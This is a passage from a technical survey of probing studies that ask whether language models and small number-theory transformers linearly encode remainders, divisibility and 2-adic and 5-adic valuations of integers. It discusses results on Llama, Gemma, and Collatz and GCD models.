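| 3 | 0 | −3.5 | −10.4 | 34.3 | 73.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 48.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 77.6 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 98.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 20 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 60.6 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 98.1 |
| 7 | 0 | −9.4 | −12.8 | −7.1 | −10.1 | −10.2 | 5.7 | −8.1 | 84.4 |
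| 8 | 14.3 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 95.4 |
| 9 | 0 | −6.9 | −8.7 | −2.9 | −1.1 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 3.3 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Divisibility by 3 or 7 is a harder test than divisibility by 2 or 5 because the last digit gives no information about it. In the 300-million-parameter Transformer, the probes for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. Among the pretrained models, Mamba 2.8B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 have a κ near 99% for n mod 3. Fu and colleagues attribute the better results to larger scale or newer models, but scale alone can't explain them, since Mamba 2.8B far outperforms Falcon-Mamba 7B on n mod 3, and Llama 3.2 1B outperforms Llama 3 8B on n mod 4.

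These scores are too high for embeddings that only add up a contribution from each digit. On n mod 3, the nine-number argument from the second section applies to any three tens digits and three units digits that cover all the remainders, so a linear probe on additive digit features must get at least nine numbers wrong in every hundred. This limits κ to 86.5%. A similar count for n mod 4 gives a limit of 73.3%. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 exceed both limits, and the two Llama 3.2 models exceed the limit for n mod 4. Their embeddings almost certainly contain features that depend on several digits jointly.

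For n mod 7, the probe succeeds only on DeepSeek-V3's embeddings. The other models' scores are mostly below zero, and GPT-2 XL's κ of −12.8% corresponds to about 3% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. This is probably because the probe gives a new number the same label as training numbers with similar embeddings. If those numbers differ from the new one by 1, 10 or 100, the label is always wrong, because none of these differences is a multiple of 7.

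A number n may be recoverable from its embedding even when a probe for n mod 7 fails. Kadlčík and colleagues fitted a sine-wave probe for n to the embeddings of the one-billion-parameter Llama model, and it misidentified only four integers: 0, 4, 977 and 999.

Even among the successful moduli, readability depends on which classes the probe must separate. For the 300-million-parameter Transformer trained on unaltered text, κ was 85.4% for n mod 10 but only 63.5% for n mod 5, corresponding to accuracies of 87% and 71%. The last digit determines n mod 5, so deriving n mod 5 from the n mod 10 probe's output would be at least 16 points more accurate than probing for it directly. A likely explanation is that a circle doesn't make remainders modulo the divisors of its period readable. For example, numbers ending in 3 and 8 have the same remainder mod 5 but are on opposite sides of the period-10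 circle.

### Numbers with several tokens

Fu and colleagues extended the test to numbers up to 999,999 in seven of the eight models, all but DeepSeek-V3. For this test, they probed the activation at the last token in a middle layer. The lowest κ across these models was 98.1% for n mod 10, 96.3% for n mod 100 and 88.4% for n mod 1000. For n mod 7, κ was between −1.8% and 2.7%.

They describe this as a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. But it often determines n mod 1000. Nine tenths of the numbers in this range have six digits, and in the Llama models the last token of such a number is its last three digits, so a probe for n mod 1000 only has to recognize that token. GPT-2's tokens are irregular, which makes its κ of 98.1% for n mod 1000 somewhat more informative. A probe for n mod 7 needs both tokens of a number like 415672, and it failed in every model,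 including Llama 3 8B, where a probe could read n mod 3 from single-token embeddings.

### What this implies for v_2 and v_5

Neither Ryskina and Knight nor Fu and colleagues fitted a probe to a valuation. Their results still limit what one could expect from such a probe, because n mod 2^K determines min(v_2(n), K), and n mod 5^K determines min(v_5(n), K).

A good parity probe only separates numbers with v_2 = 0 from the rest. Telling v_2 = 1 from v_2 ≥ 2 requires n mod 4, and the 300-million-parameter Transformer provides almost no evidence for this step, as the previous section explained. In Llama 3.2 3B, the n mod 4 probe is right for about 99% of integers, so converting its answers to valuations would give v_2, capped at 2, at least as accurately. Separate probes for divisibility by 2 and by 4 both scored 100% on Ryskina and Knight's FastText vectors with digit strings, which directly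 supports both steps.

Computing the 2-adic valuation of n with a cap of 3 requires n mod 8. Predicting n mod 4 perfectly and guessing the rest would give a κ of 42.9% for n mod 8, and most of the pretrained models score near or below that. DeepSeek-V3 is the clear exception, with a κ of 95.4%, or about 40 errors in a thousand integers. Even if every error fell on a multiple of 8, the probe would still identify 85 of the 125 multiples. Fu and colleagues did not test the single-token embeddings for n mod 16 or any higher power of 2.

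The evidence for v_5 is even more limited. The near-perfect scores for n mod 5 and n mod 10 show that the embeddings separate multiples of 5 from other numbers, but not whether a probe can tell 25 from 35. Testing that would require a probe for n mod 25. The remainders n mod 100 and n mod 1000 determine v_5 up to caps of 2 and 3, but a probe could achieve the reported scores for them on longer numbers just by recognizing the last token.

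All of these inferences require looking up the valuation after the probe predicts a remainder. A direct linear probe for v_2 capped at 3 would have to put the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7 modulo 8 in one class and 2 and 6 in another. The drop in score from n mod 10 to n mod 5 in the 300-million-parameter Transformer shows that merging classes can make a quantity harder for a linear probe to read, so a high remainder score can't replace a direct test of the valuation.

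## How does probe accuracy change from layer to layer in language models?

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe's accuracy can rise or fall after the embedding. Probes accurately recover a number given in the prompt after the first few layers and almost to the end of the network, but if the model has to compute the number, accuracy starts low and rises with depth. Most of this evidence concerns whole numbers and decimal digits. The evidence on remainders is mostly for the moduli 2, 5, 10 and 100, and no published study appears to have followed a valuation through the layers.

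### Numbers in the prompt

Levy and Geva fitted their circular probes, one per digit, to 1,800 of the numbers up to 2000 and tested them on the other 200. A number counts as correct only if every digit is right, and a random guess would be right once in 2,000 tries. The table gives the accuracy for seven of their fifteen bases, averaged from the third layer onward.

| Base | The last digit is | Digits in 2000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
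|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n mod 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% |
| 3 | n mod 3 | 7 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | n mod 4 | 6 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | n mod 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 7 | n mod 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | n mod 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 1000 | n mod 1000 | 2 | 0% | 1% |

When a probe gets the whole number right, it also gets the last digit right. In these layers of Llama 3 8B, the probes therefore give the correct n mod 10 at least 91% of the time on average. The same lower bound applies to n mod 2 and n mod 5, which can be computed from n mod 10.

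The table doesn't show how accurately the probes read n mod 3, n mod 4 or n mod 7. In base 7, for example, the last digit is n mod 7. The score would still be 8% if the probes guessed that digit at random, getting it right one time in seven, and got all three of the other digits right 56% of the time. The probes could equally have read n mod 7 perfectly and made all their mistakes on the higher digits.

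The two bottom rows come from the same activations. Joining the decimal digits gives n mod 1000 for at least 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B, but the base-1000 probe gets almost none right because the points on its circle are only 0.36 degrees apart. So a low score on a circle with many points is not evidence that the activations lack the remainder.

The base-5 scores are evidence that the models have combined digits. If n has tens digit t and units digit u, its second base-5 digit from the right is 2t mod 5 when u is less than 5, and (2t + 1) mod 5 otherwise. For example, it is 4 for 72 and 0 for 77. If the activations contained only additive digit features, a least-squares probe could use the tens digit to narrow the answer to two neighbouring points on a circle of the five possible values. It couldn't use the units digit to choose between them, because the direction from one point to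 the next depends on the tens digit, and these directions average to zero. The probe would therefore predict the midpoint and be right about half the time.

Additive features would limit accuracy on whole numbers to about 50% in base 5, and both models exceed this. Mistral 7B gives each digit its own token, so its layers must have combined the digits. Probing an untrained network would show how much of this comes from training.

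According to Levy and Geva, accuracy was especially low before the third layer and varied considerably between layers after that. It rises early mostly because information from a number's other tokens reaches the last one. In Llama 3 8B, this matters for the four-digit numbers, which make up just over half of the total. However, the last token alone determines n mod 10, so accuracy for n mod 10 would probably start high. In Mistral's best layer, the base-10 probes identified all 200 test numbers.

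Levy and Geva also tested the Llama 3 8B probes, without retraining them, on the numbers from zero to fifty written as words. Accuracy peaked at layer 14, where the probes got 35 of the 51 numbers right (68.6%). For numbers written in digits, accuracy was already high at layer 3. Words probably take more layers because the model has to convert a phrase like "forty-two" into digits.

Štefánik and colleagues probed every layer of six Llama, OLMo and Phi models for the numbers in about 700,000 passages of ordinary text. The passages came from eight datasets, including recipes, legal documents, mathematics problems and lists of medical codes. The sine-wave probes predict n itself, from 0 to 999, and were tested on numbers that did not occur in their training data. Accuracy was above 80% in all but two cases and above 90% in most, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

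Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers. A few of the probe's sine waves carried nearly all the information in the middle layers, but in the first and last layers the information was spread over most of the waves. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that these scattered features also carry information about language, which makes the number harder to recover in varied text. Another likely reason for the last layer's lower scores is that its activation determines the next token, which is usually a word after a quantity in a recipe.

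The middle layers also represent numbers in much the same way as one another. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on one intermediate layer worked well on the others. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a single probe on all layers but one, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on any held-out intermediate layer. They attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, which carries earlier layers' contributions forward. A flat accuracy curve can therefore mean that one early layer added the information and later layers left it in place.

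These high scores are for n itself, and a direct linear probe for n mod 7 could still fail at the same layers.

A remainder modulo 7 depends on every token of a number, but the last position of a long number may not contain all of them. Štefánik and colleagues tested this on news articles with numbers of two to six tokens. At the last token of the number, their probe recovered the previous token with 99% accuracy in the one-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The last position of 8302080, which is split into 830, 208 and 0, therefore probably contains all three parts, but this doesn't show whether the model combines them into a remainder.

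Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of probe. TunedLens, a general tool that translates an intermediate activation into a prediction over the model's whole vocabulary, recovered the earlier number tokens at most half the time and no more than two positions back. Those results alone would suggest that the last position loses most of a long number.

### Results the model has to compute

The prompt "327+471=" does not contain the sum, so a probe can only find it after the model has done some arithmetic. Sun and colleagues looked for the sum across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, fitting probes on 560 additions and testing them on 240. They chose the problems so that the model got about half of them wrong.

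The probes predicted the hundreds digit of the sum. The sums ranged from 200 to 999, so guessing is right about one time in eight. Softmax, circular and MLP probes for the digit the model was about to write became gradually more accurate with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. With 240 test problems, the margin of error is three or four percentage points, which is too large to rank the three types of probe. Linear regression failed at every depth, probably because the activations encode the sum's size linearly but too roughly to round to the right digit.

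Probes for the correct digit did about equally well, exceeding 90% accuracy in the late layers. This is surprising because the model's own digit was wrong in half of the problems, so a probe that read off the model's answer would have scored about 50%.

To test whether the probe was doing the addition itself, Sun and colleagues looked for the two numbers being added. At layer 5, MLP probes recovered their ones digits with 95% and 100% accuracy, and the other digits with 88% to over 99%, but probes for the sum failed at that layer. They argue that a probe that could add should have succeeded wherever the two numbers were available. This argument is incomplete, because learning to add from 560 examples is much harder than recognizing a digit, and a probe at a later layer could still do the last part of the calculation. Sun and colleagues themselves conclude only that the probes probably refine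 partial and noisy information about the result.

Accuracy rose more steeply in word problems that the model solved in written steps, with a sharp increase between layers 15 and 20. The softmax and MLP probes then predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and the circular probe with about 85%. Accuracy for the correct digit was between 80% and 90% at the best layers.

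None of this directly concerns remainders, since the hundreds digit mostly reflects the size of the sum.

Štefánik and colleagues probed for the results of all four basic arithmetic operations with prompts such as "The result of 27 + 45 is". In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, probes on the output activations recovered sums with nearly 100% accuracy and products with about 80%.

In the main text of their study, they argue that the probe recovers sums more precisely at early layers than previous work had shown, which counts against the idea that the model refines its answer gradually. In the appendix, the average distance between the probe's answer and the correct one falls gradually across the layers of Llama 3.2 3B for every operation. These findings are compatible because the average error would also fall gradually if each layer increased the number of problems the probe answers exactly.

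They also compared the probes with what the model finally wrote:

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Probe finds the correct result when the model is wrong | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Probe finds the correct result when the model is right | 98.6% | 99.97% | 73.9% | 94.1% |

The table uses a generous criterion, counting the probe as successful if it succeeds at any layer. For multiplication, the probe succeeds much more often when the model is right, as one would expect if both depend on the same calculation. For division, the probe's success rate is almost the same whether the model is right or wrong. The model may compute the quotient and then fail to write it, or the probe may be predicting the quotient from the two numbers in the prompt without the model having computed it. Oddly, in more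 than 10% of division cases, the probe gives the correct result just before the fifth layer but not just after it.

### Remainders of a sum

Barman and colleagues probed directly for remainders of a computed result in versions of Llama 3.2 1B that they had fine-tuned to add numbers of up to 15 digits. They generated 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, used ridge regression to fit circular probes on three quarters of the pairs, and tested the probes on the rest.

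One version of the model was fine-tuned on text alone. The other, called auxiliary, also received each number's Fourier features with its tokens, and extra training objectives rewarded it for representing groups of digits, the length of the answer and the carries. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the position where the answer begins.

| Quantity | Plain | Auxiliary | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
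| a mod 10 | 87.0% | 99.6% | 10% |
| b mod 10 | 98.1% | 99.8% | 10% |
| (a + b) mod 2 | 62.5% | 100.0% | 50% |
| (a + b) mod 5 | 25.4% | 95.8% | 20% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | 12.7% | 84.8% | 10% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 1.4% | 9.6% | 1% |

After plain fine-tuning, probes can read the last digits of the two numbers, but their accuracy on the last digit of the sum is barely above chance. This is hard to reconcile with the model's answers, which were right for 94.4% of new additions within the training range. About half of the pairs have a sum below 1000, which Llama's tokenizer writes as a single token, so the model must have computed the last digit by the time it writes that token. A probe that read the digit perfectly for those pairs and guessed for the others would score 55%.

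The circular probe may read the last digit poorly because of the layer it was trained on. Barman and colleagues give one score for each quantity and do not name the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum only became readable late in the network, so a probe at a middle layer of the fine-tuned Llama could easily be too early. The probe could also be at the wrong token position, for instance if the model writes a space before the number. Or the last digit may be linearly readable with ten separate scores but not lie on a circle. Plotting the accuracy of a circular probe and a softmax probe at every layer would help to decide between these explanations.

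Behavioural evidence also suggests that a pretrained model tracks the last digit of a sum. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time and found that most of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, so they were still correct modulo 10.

In the auxiliary model, the probe for (a + b) mod 10 is less accurate than the activations allow. The parity probe is always right, so combining it with the modulo-5 probe would give the last digit of the sum with 95.8% accuracy, 11 percentage points more than the direct probe. The direct probe's lower accuracy is consistent with the narrow gap between neighbouring points on the circle of period 10.

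If the errors in the angle follow a bell curve, the 9.6% accuracy for modulo 100 corresponds to a typical error of about four steps out of 100, so the probe would usually be close to the right remainder even when it misses.

Models may have several circles because large ones are imprecise. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests this in its post *a geometric calculator* to explain why a model with a circle of period 100 would also need circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, though it calls the question open. On the circle of period 100, 17 lies very close to 16 and 18, but the circle of period 2 separates it from both by parity.

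The auxiliary model's scores show what an activation can hold, but they are weak evidence about ordinary language models. This model's inputs already contained cos(2πa/10) and cos(2πb/10), and its training objectives rewarded it for representing parts of the sum. The clearer remainders also did not give it a general method for addition. Its accuracy was 26.7% on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training, compared with 0.1% for the plain model, but fell to 0.1% with three or four extra digits. Barman and colleagues conclude that readable remainders are not enough for stable addition of longer numbers. However, their probes used only numbers below 1000, so the remainders may no longer be readable in the long sums where the model fails.

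### Accuracy by layer

The table lists the main results. All the probes are linear except the MLP probes for the ones digits in Gemma 2 2B. "Answer" means the position where the answer begins.

| Quantity | Model | Position | Layer | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n up to 2000, by decimal digits | Llama 3 8B | Last token of n | Average from layer 3 on | 91% | 0.05% |
| n up to 2000, by decimal digits | Mistral 7B | Last token of n | Best layer | 100% | 0.05% |
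| n up to 50, in words | Llama 3 8B | Last token of n | 14 | 68.6% | 2% |
| n up to 999, in ordinary text | Six models | Token of n | Nearly all except first and last | Above 80% | 0.1% |
| a mod 10 and b mod 10 | Gemma 2 2B | Equals sign | 5, the only one reported | 95% and 100% | 10% |
| Hundreds digit of a + b | Gemma 2 2B | Equals sign | Last four or five of 26 | Above 90% | About 12% |
| b mod 10 | Llama 3.2 1B, plain | Answer | Not reported | 98.1% | 10% |
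| (a + b) mod 10 | Llama 3.2 1B, plain | Answer | Not reported | 12.7% | 10% |
| (a + b) mod 10 | Llama 3.2 1B, auxiliary | Answer | Not reported | 84.8% | 10% |

The rows differ in model, position and type of probe, so comparing two accuracies rarely isolates the effect of depth. Only comparisons within one study can isolate it, and the studies that report accuracy at every layer probed for whole numbers or single digits.

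### Valuations and divisibility by 3, 4 or 7

There also appears to be no published layer-by-layer probe for divisibility by 3, 4 or 7 in a pretrained language model. The closest result for 7 is from Fu and colleagues, whose probes for n mod 7 failed on longer numbers, but that test covered only a middle layer of each model.

Levy and Geva's scores in bases 2 and 5 are the nearest results for valuations, because the base-p digits of n also give v_p(n). In Llama 3 8B, the base-5 score implies an accuracy of at least 67% on v_5, compared with 80% for always answering 0. The base-2 score implies at least 16% on v_2, compared with 50% for always answering 0. The true accuracies could be much higher, because the scores also count errors in digits above the last nonzero one, which don't affect the valuation.

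The same probes could provide the missing curves without new activations. Scoring only the last digit in bases 3, 4 and 7 would give n mod 3, n mod 4 and n mod 7 at every layer, and counting the predicted trailing zeros in bases 2 and 5 would give the valuations. The test set would have to be larger, though, because among 200 numbers only about eight are multiples of 25 and one or two are multiples of 125.

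The accuracy curve would also depend on the prompt. In the studies above, the model reads a number by itself, continues a text or does basic arithmetic, and none of these tasks requires a remainder modulo 7. A model might compute one only when a question requires it, so the curve for "Is 8302080 divisible by 7?" could look quite different from the curve for 8302080 alone.

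## What do probes find in transformers trained on number-theoretic tasks?

Small transformers trained on number theory are a better place than language models to look for remainders and valuations, because their tasks depend on these quantities. Gomezjurado fitted remainder probes to a model trained on the Collatz map. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but they were equally accurate on an untrained network. No one appears to have probed such a model for valuations, although the answers of several models depend on valuations up to a cap.

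### Remainders in a Collatz model

Gomezjurado's transformer reads the digits of n and writes the digits of T(n), which is n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. In base 8, 72 is 110 and the answer is 44 (36 in decimal). Changing the last digit to 1 gives 111 (73 in decimal), and the answer becomes 334 (220 in decimal). The last digit affects every digit of the answer because its parity decides which formula applies.

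The probes are logistic regressions on the final encoder states, averaged over the digits of n. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the targets were the last four binary digits of n, which give n mod 16. Gomezjurado used 5,000 integers and held out a fifth of them. After 2,000 training steps, the parity probe was 99.7% accurate, while the model's own answers were only 38% accurate. Taken alone, these results suggest that the encoder learns parity long before the rest of the model can use it.

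The base offers a simpler explanation. In base 8, the last digit d_0 is n mod 8, so it determines the first three binary digits by itself. The fourth also depends on whether the next digit, d_1, is odd:

n mod 16 = d_0 + 8 · (d_1 mod 2)

For 72, this gives 0 + 8 · 1 = 8. The formula treats the two digits separately, so a linear probe can read n mod 16 from additive digit features. The need for a second digit may also explain why the fourth binary digit was harder to read in the encoder's early layers.

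Averaging discards the order of the digits, so the encoder must first combine each digit with its position. A nonlinear layer with random weights can do this, because it generally produces a different vector for each pair of digit and position. Numbers up to 10,000 have at most five digits in base 8, which makes 40 pairs. The encoder states have 256 dimensions, where 40 vectors are almost always linearly independent, so a linear probe can still recover the digit at each position after averaging.

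In the revised paper, Gomezjurado compares the trained encoder with two baselines, one-hot digits and an encoder with random weights. The table gives probe accuracy on integers the model did not see in training. The model generalized near step 44,000.

| Input to the probe | n mod 16 | Carry into the second-to-last digit | First digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot digits | 100% | 100% | 60.7% |
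| Random encoder | 100% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The carry is as easy to read as the remainder because it depends only on the last digit. When n is odd, the carry from 3n + 1 is 0 if n ends in 1, 1 if it ends in 3, and 2 if it ends in 5 or 7.

Only the first digit of T(n) distinguishes the trained encoder from the baselines, because it depends on both ends of the number. On that digit, the fully trained encoder beats the one-hot digits by 38.8 points, but the random encoder already beats them by 24.5. With only the one-hot baseline, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from training.

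The same thing happens in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Gomezjurado gave it base-8 numbers and probed the last position. When the model's weights were random, the probes recovered n mod 2, n mod 4 and n mod 8 perfectly, and n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 with accuracies between 73% and 94%. If each digit is its own token, the last digit alone would give 50% on n mod 16, so random attention must bring in some information about the digit before it. From pretraining step 1,000 onward, accuracy on n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 was 100%.

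A larger model, Pythia-1.4B, got none of its Collatz answers right before fine-tuning. Linear probes on its activations still perfectly recovered n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8, the second of which is the last digit of the correct answer.

*Represented Is Not Computed* found that some targets were nearly as readable before training as afterwards. It measures success by R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. This is a loose standard for remainders. An R² of 0.9 on n mod 10 leaves a typical error of about 0.9, so rounding the prediction would give the wrong remainder more than half the time.

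### What training adds to the encoder

To find out what the Collatz encoder had learned, Gomezjurado froze it and trained a new decoder on its output. The encoder came from a model trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 integers. The table compares this encoder with a frozen random encoder and with a whole model trained from scratch. The percentages show how many new integers had every digit of the answer right.

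| Encoder | 1,000 training integers, step 2,000 | 1,000 training integers, step 18,000 | 50,000 training integers, step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, frozen | 94.7% | 96.1% | 98.6% and 98.9% |
| Random, frozen | 21.6% | 26.9% | 99.7% and 99.8% |
| Trained from scratch with the decoder | 30.7% | 37.3% | 100% in both runs |

With only 1,000 integers, the trained encoder gives more than three times the accuracy of the random one. The first digit of T(n) may explain this difference, since a probe on the trained encoder can read it after a few hundred examples, while a probe on the random encoder does worse however many examples it gets. Remainders can't explain it, because a linear probe learns n mod 8 from about the same number of labelled examples on either encoder. With 50,000 integers, the trained encoder has no advantage, because the new decoder can learn the task from random features.

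The encoder's changes during training also fit this explanation. Gomezjurado froze the encoder at six points in its training and trained a new decoder on each frozen version for 1,000 steps. The decoder's accuracy was 30.3% with the encoder from step 2,000, 59.6% with the one from step 50,000 and 92.9% with the one from step 200,000. A probe for n mod 16 had already reached 100% at step 2,000, so it could not have detected this improvement. The experiment used one random seed, so the exact percentages could vary.

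Gomezjurado also tested whether the encoder's features help with finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. A new GCD decoder on the frozen Collatz encoder reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a GCD model trained from scratch. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so if the test pairs were uniformly random, always answering 1 would do almost as well as the new decoder. In the other direction, a Collatz decoder on a frozen GCD encoder reached 9.5%, compared with 86.1% from scratch. A difference in input format may explain much of this failure, because the GCD encoder had learned to read two numbers in one sequence.

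**Erasing parity.** In the first version of the paper, Gomezjurado also tested whether the model depends on the parity probe's direction by removing it from the encoder states and measuring the drop in accuracy. The largest drop was 8.2 percentage points, at step 18,000, and by step 22,000 it was 0.3 points.

The model needs parity to determine whether to halve or triple n, so a drop of 0.3 points means that the decoder can get parity without that direction. This is easy to explain in base 8, where the last digit has eight possible values. If their vectors are linearly independent in 256 dimensions, they generally remain independent after one direction is removed, and a newly fitted probe could then still read parity perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the model briefly relied on one direction, but not that it ever stopped using parity.

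### A remainder that the digits don't give away

Remainders modulo 3 would be a better test in base 8, because no linear probe can read them perfectly from additive digit features. Computing these remainders would help a model little with the Collatz task, but it would help with integer division by 3, which Gomezjurado also trained models to do.

Long division goes through the digits from left to right and carries a remainder r from each digit to the next. In base 8, the rule is

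new r = (8r + d) mod 3 = (2r + d) mod 3.

Dividing 72 by 3 in base 8, where 72 is written 110, gives remainders 1, 0 and 0 and quotient digits 0, 3 and 0, which is 24. Each remainder can depend on all the digits so far. In base 6, a previous remainder r and current digit d give the new remainder (6r + d) mod 3 = d mod 3, which depends only on the current digit.

This difference greatly affects how much training data the model needs. The model needed about 430 training integers to answer 90% of new problems correctly in base 6, and 2,408 or 3,156 in base 8, depending on the random seed. With 8,000 training integers, the base-8 model answered essentially all new problems correctly.

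The Collatz step, in which a model computes 3n + 1, follows a similar pattern. In base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry in, so a change in the last digit can affect the first. The 90% threshold was about 410 integers in base 6 and 6,200 in base 8.

Gomezjurado reports no probes on the division models. A probe for the running remainder at each digit would be informative in base 8, because it would have to detect a combination of digits that the task requires. It would still need a random encoder as a baseline.

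### Collatz models that count powers of 2

Most other evidence about transformers trained on number-theoretic tasks comes from their answers, not from probes. Answers can show which distinctions a model makes, but not whether a linear probe could find those distinctions in its activations.

The best evidence on valuations comes from Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, who trained models to take many Collatz steps at once. Starting from an odd n, the computation has two loops:

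1. Replace n by (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. This takes k steps and ends at a peak.
2. Halve the peak until the result is odd. This takes k′ steps.

Charton works through n = 27 in *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*. The first loop goes from 27 to 41 to 62, so k = 2. The second loop goes from 62 to 31, so k′ = 1, and the answer is 31.

Both loop lengths are valuations. The first becomes easy to see after adding 1 to each number. The sequence 27, 41, 62 turns into 28, 42, 63, where each step multiplies by 3/2. This removes one factor of 2, so the loop ends when none are left:

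k = v_2(n + 1) and k′ = v_2(peak)

For 27, these are v_2(28) = 2 and v_2(62) = 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million odd integers below 10^12. Accuracy was 99.7% in the best bases (16, 24 and 32), 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Accuracy rose in sudden jumps and levelled off at the same values in different bases, because the models learned one class of inputs at a time. Within a class, they got nearly every answer right or nearly every answer wrong.

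Each class is a residue class modulo a power of 2, and each has its own pair of loop lengths. The models learned them roughly in this order:

| Odd inputs with | Binary ending | k | k′ | Share of odd inputs | Total accuracy once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n mod 8 = 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| n mod 16 = 11 | 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| n mod 16 = 13 | 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
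| n mod 32 = 7 | 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

The number 27 ends in 1011 in binary, so it belongs to the second class. The base-11 model, which had 37% accuracy, had learned only the first two classes.

Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both loop lengths. For example, if k = 1, then n has the form 4m + 1 and the peak is (3n + 1)/2 = 6m + 2. Halving the peak once gives 3m + 1. If m is even, 3m + 1 is odd, so the loop ends with k′ = 1, and n ends in 001. If m is odd, the loop continues, and the next binary digit of n determines whether k′ is exactly 2 or larger.

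The errors suggest that the models cap the valuations they use. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers are the correct answer multiplied by a power of 2, as if the model had stopped the second loop too early. The base-27 model, for example, handles k′ up to 3 when k = 1 and treats every larger k′ as 3. For n = 213, the peak is 320, which has a valuation of 6, so the correct answer is 320/64 = 5. A model that stops after three halvings would answer 40.

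The cap is even clearer when the model predicts only the peak. Accuracy then stops near 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, or 1 − 2^(−K), the share of odd integers for which k is at most K. The base-13 model, at 50%, treats every k as 1. The base-21 model, at 75%, is correct for k = 1 and treats every larger k as 2. Both behave as if they used min(v_2(n + 1), K), the quantity that a capped valuation probe would be trained to predict.

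Charton and Narayanan also trained models to output k and k′ directly, which is as close as anyone has come to training a transformer on valuations alone. The models reached 100% accuracy in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the binary ending is visible in the digits. In odd bases, they always answered 1 for both numbers and stayed at 25%. Most bases did worse on this task than on the full computation. Base 30, for example, scored 56%, compared with 89%. Charton and Narayanan suggest that always answering 1 for both gets at least one number right in 75% of cases, which makes it hard for training to improve on it. A model's failure to output a valuation is therefore poor evidence that a similar model can't compute it as part of a larger task.

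**Which base to probe.** The odd-base models would be the most interesting ones to probe. Since 27 is one less than a multiple of 4, the remainder of n modulo 4 in base 27 is an alternating sum of the digits:

n mod 4 = (d_0 − d_1 + d_2 − …) mod 4

A linear probe can't perfectly recover n mod 4 from additive base-27 digit features, even among odd numbers. The numbers 27 and 83 have remainder 3, and 29 and 81 have remainder 1, but the two pairs contain the same base-27 digits at each place. A perfect probe for n mod 4 would therefore need features that combine digits, unlike the probes for n mod 16 in base 8.

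When Charton and Narayanan trained models to convert numbers from odd bases into bases 2, 8, 24 and 32, accuracy stayed below 0.2%. This failure doesn't rule out that n mod 8 or n mod 16 can be read from a model's activations, because conversion requires every digit of the result, about 40 of them in binary, while the models above needed only the last few.

### Greatest common divisors

Charton found similar behaviour in models trained to compute GCDs. For any prime p, the GCD's valuation is the smaller of the two numbers' valuations:

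v_p(gcd(a, b)) = min(v_p(a), v_p(b))

Charton (2023), *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to compute the GCD of pairs of integers up to a million. The base-10 model got 84.7% of random pairs right, but it could produce only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, namely the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. Its accuracy was high because small GCDs are common.

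The model's wrong answers were also predictable. For almost all pairs with a given GCD, it answered with the largest number on its list that divides that GCD. It answered 1 for GCD 7, 5 for GCD 15, and 16 for GCD 32. The model thus behaved as if it capped v_2 at 4 and v_5 at 2 and ignored all other primes.

In base 2, the rule amounts to counting the zeros at the end of each number and taking the smaller count. For 8 (1000 in binary) and 12 (1100), the counts are 3 and 2, so the answer is 2² = 4. Larger bases limit which powers of 2 the model learns. In base 210, it learned divisibility by 4 but not by 8, and in base 420, by 16 but not by 32. In those bases, 4 and 16 are the largest powers of 2 for which the last two digits determine divisibility.

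New prime powers appeared in steps during training. The base-30 model learned 25 at around epoch 50 (an epoch is 300,000 examples), 8 at around epoch 220 and 27 at epoch 660. Each time, it also learned the products of the new prime power and the divisors it had already learned. This resembles the ladder of valuation probes. Fitting probes at regular points in training could test whether the encoder's activations change at the same steps.

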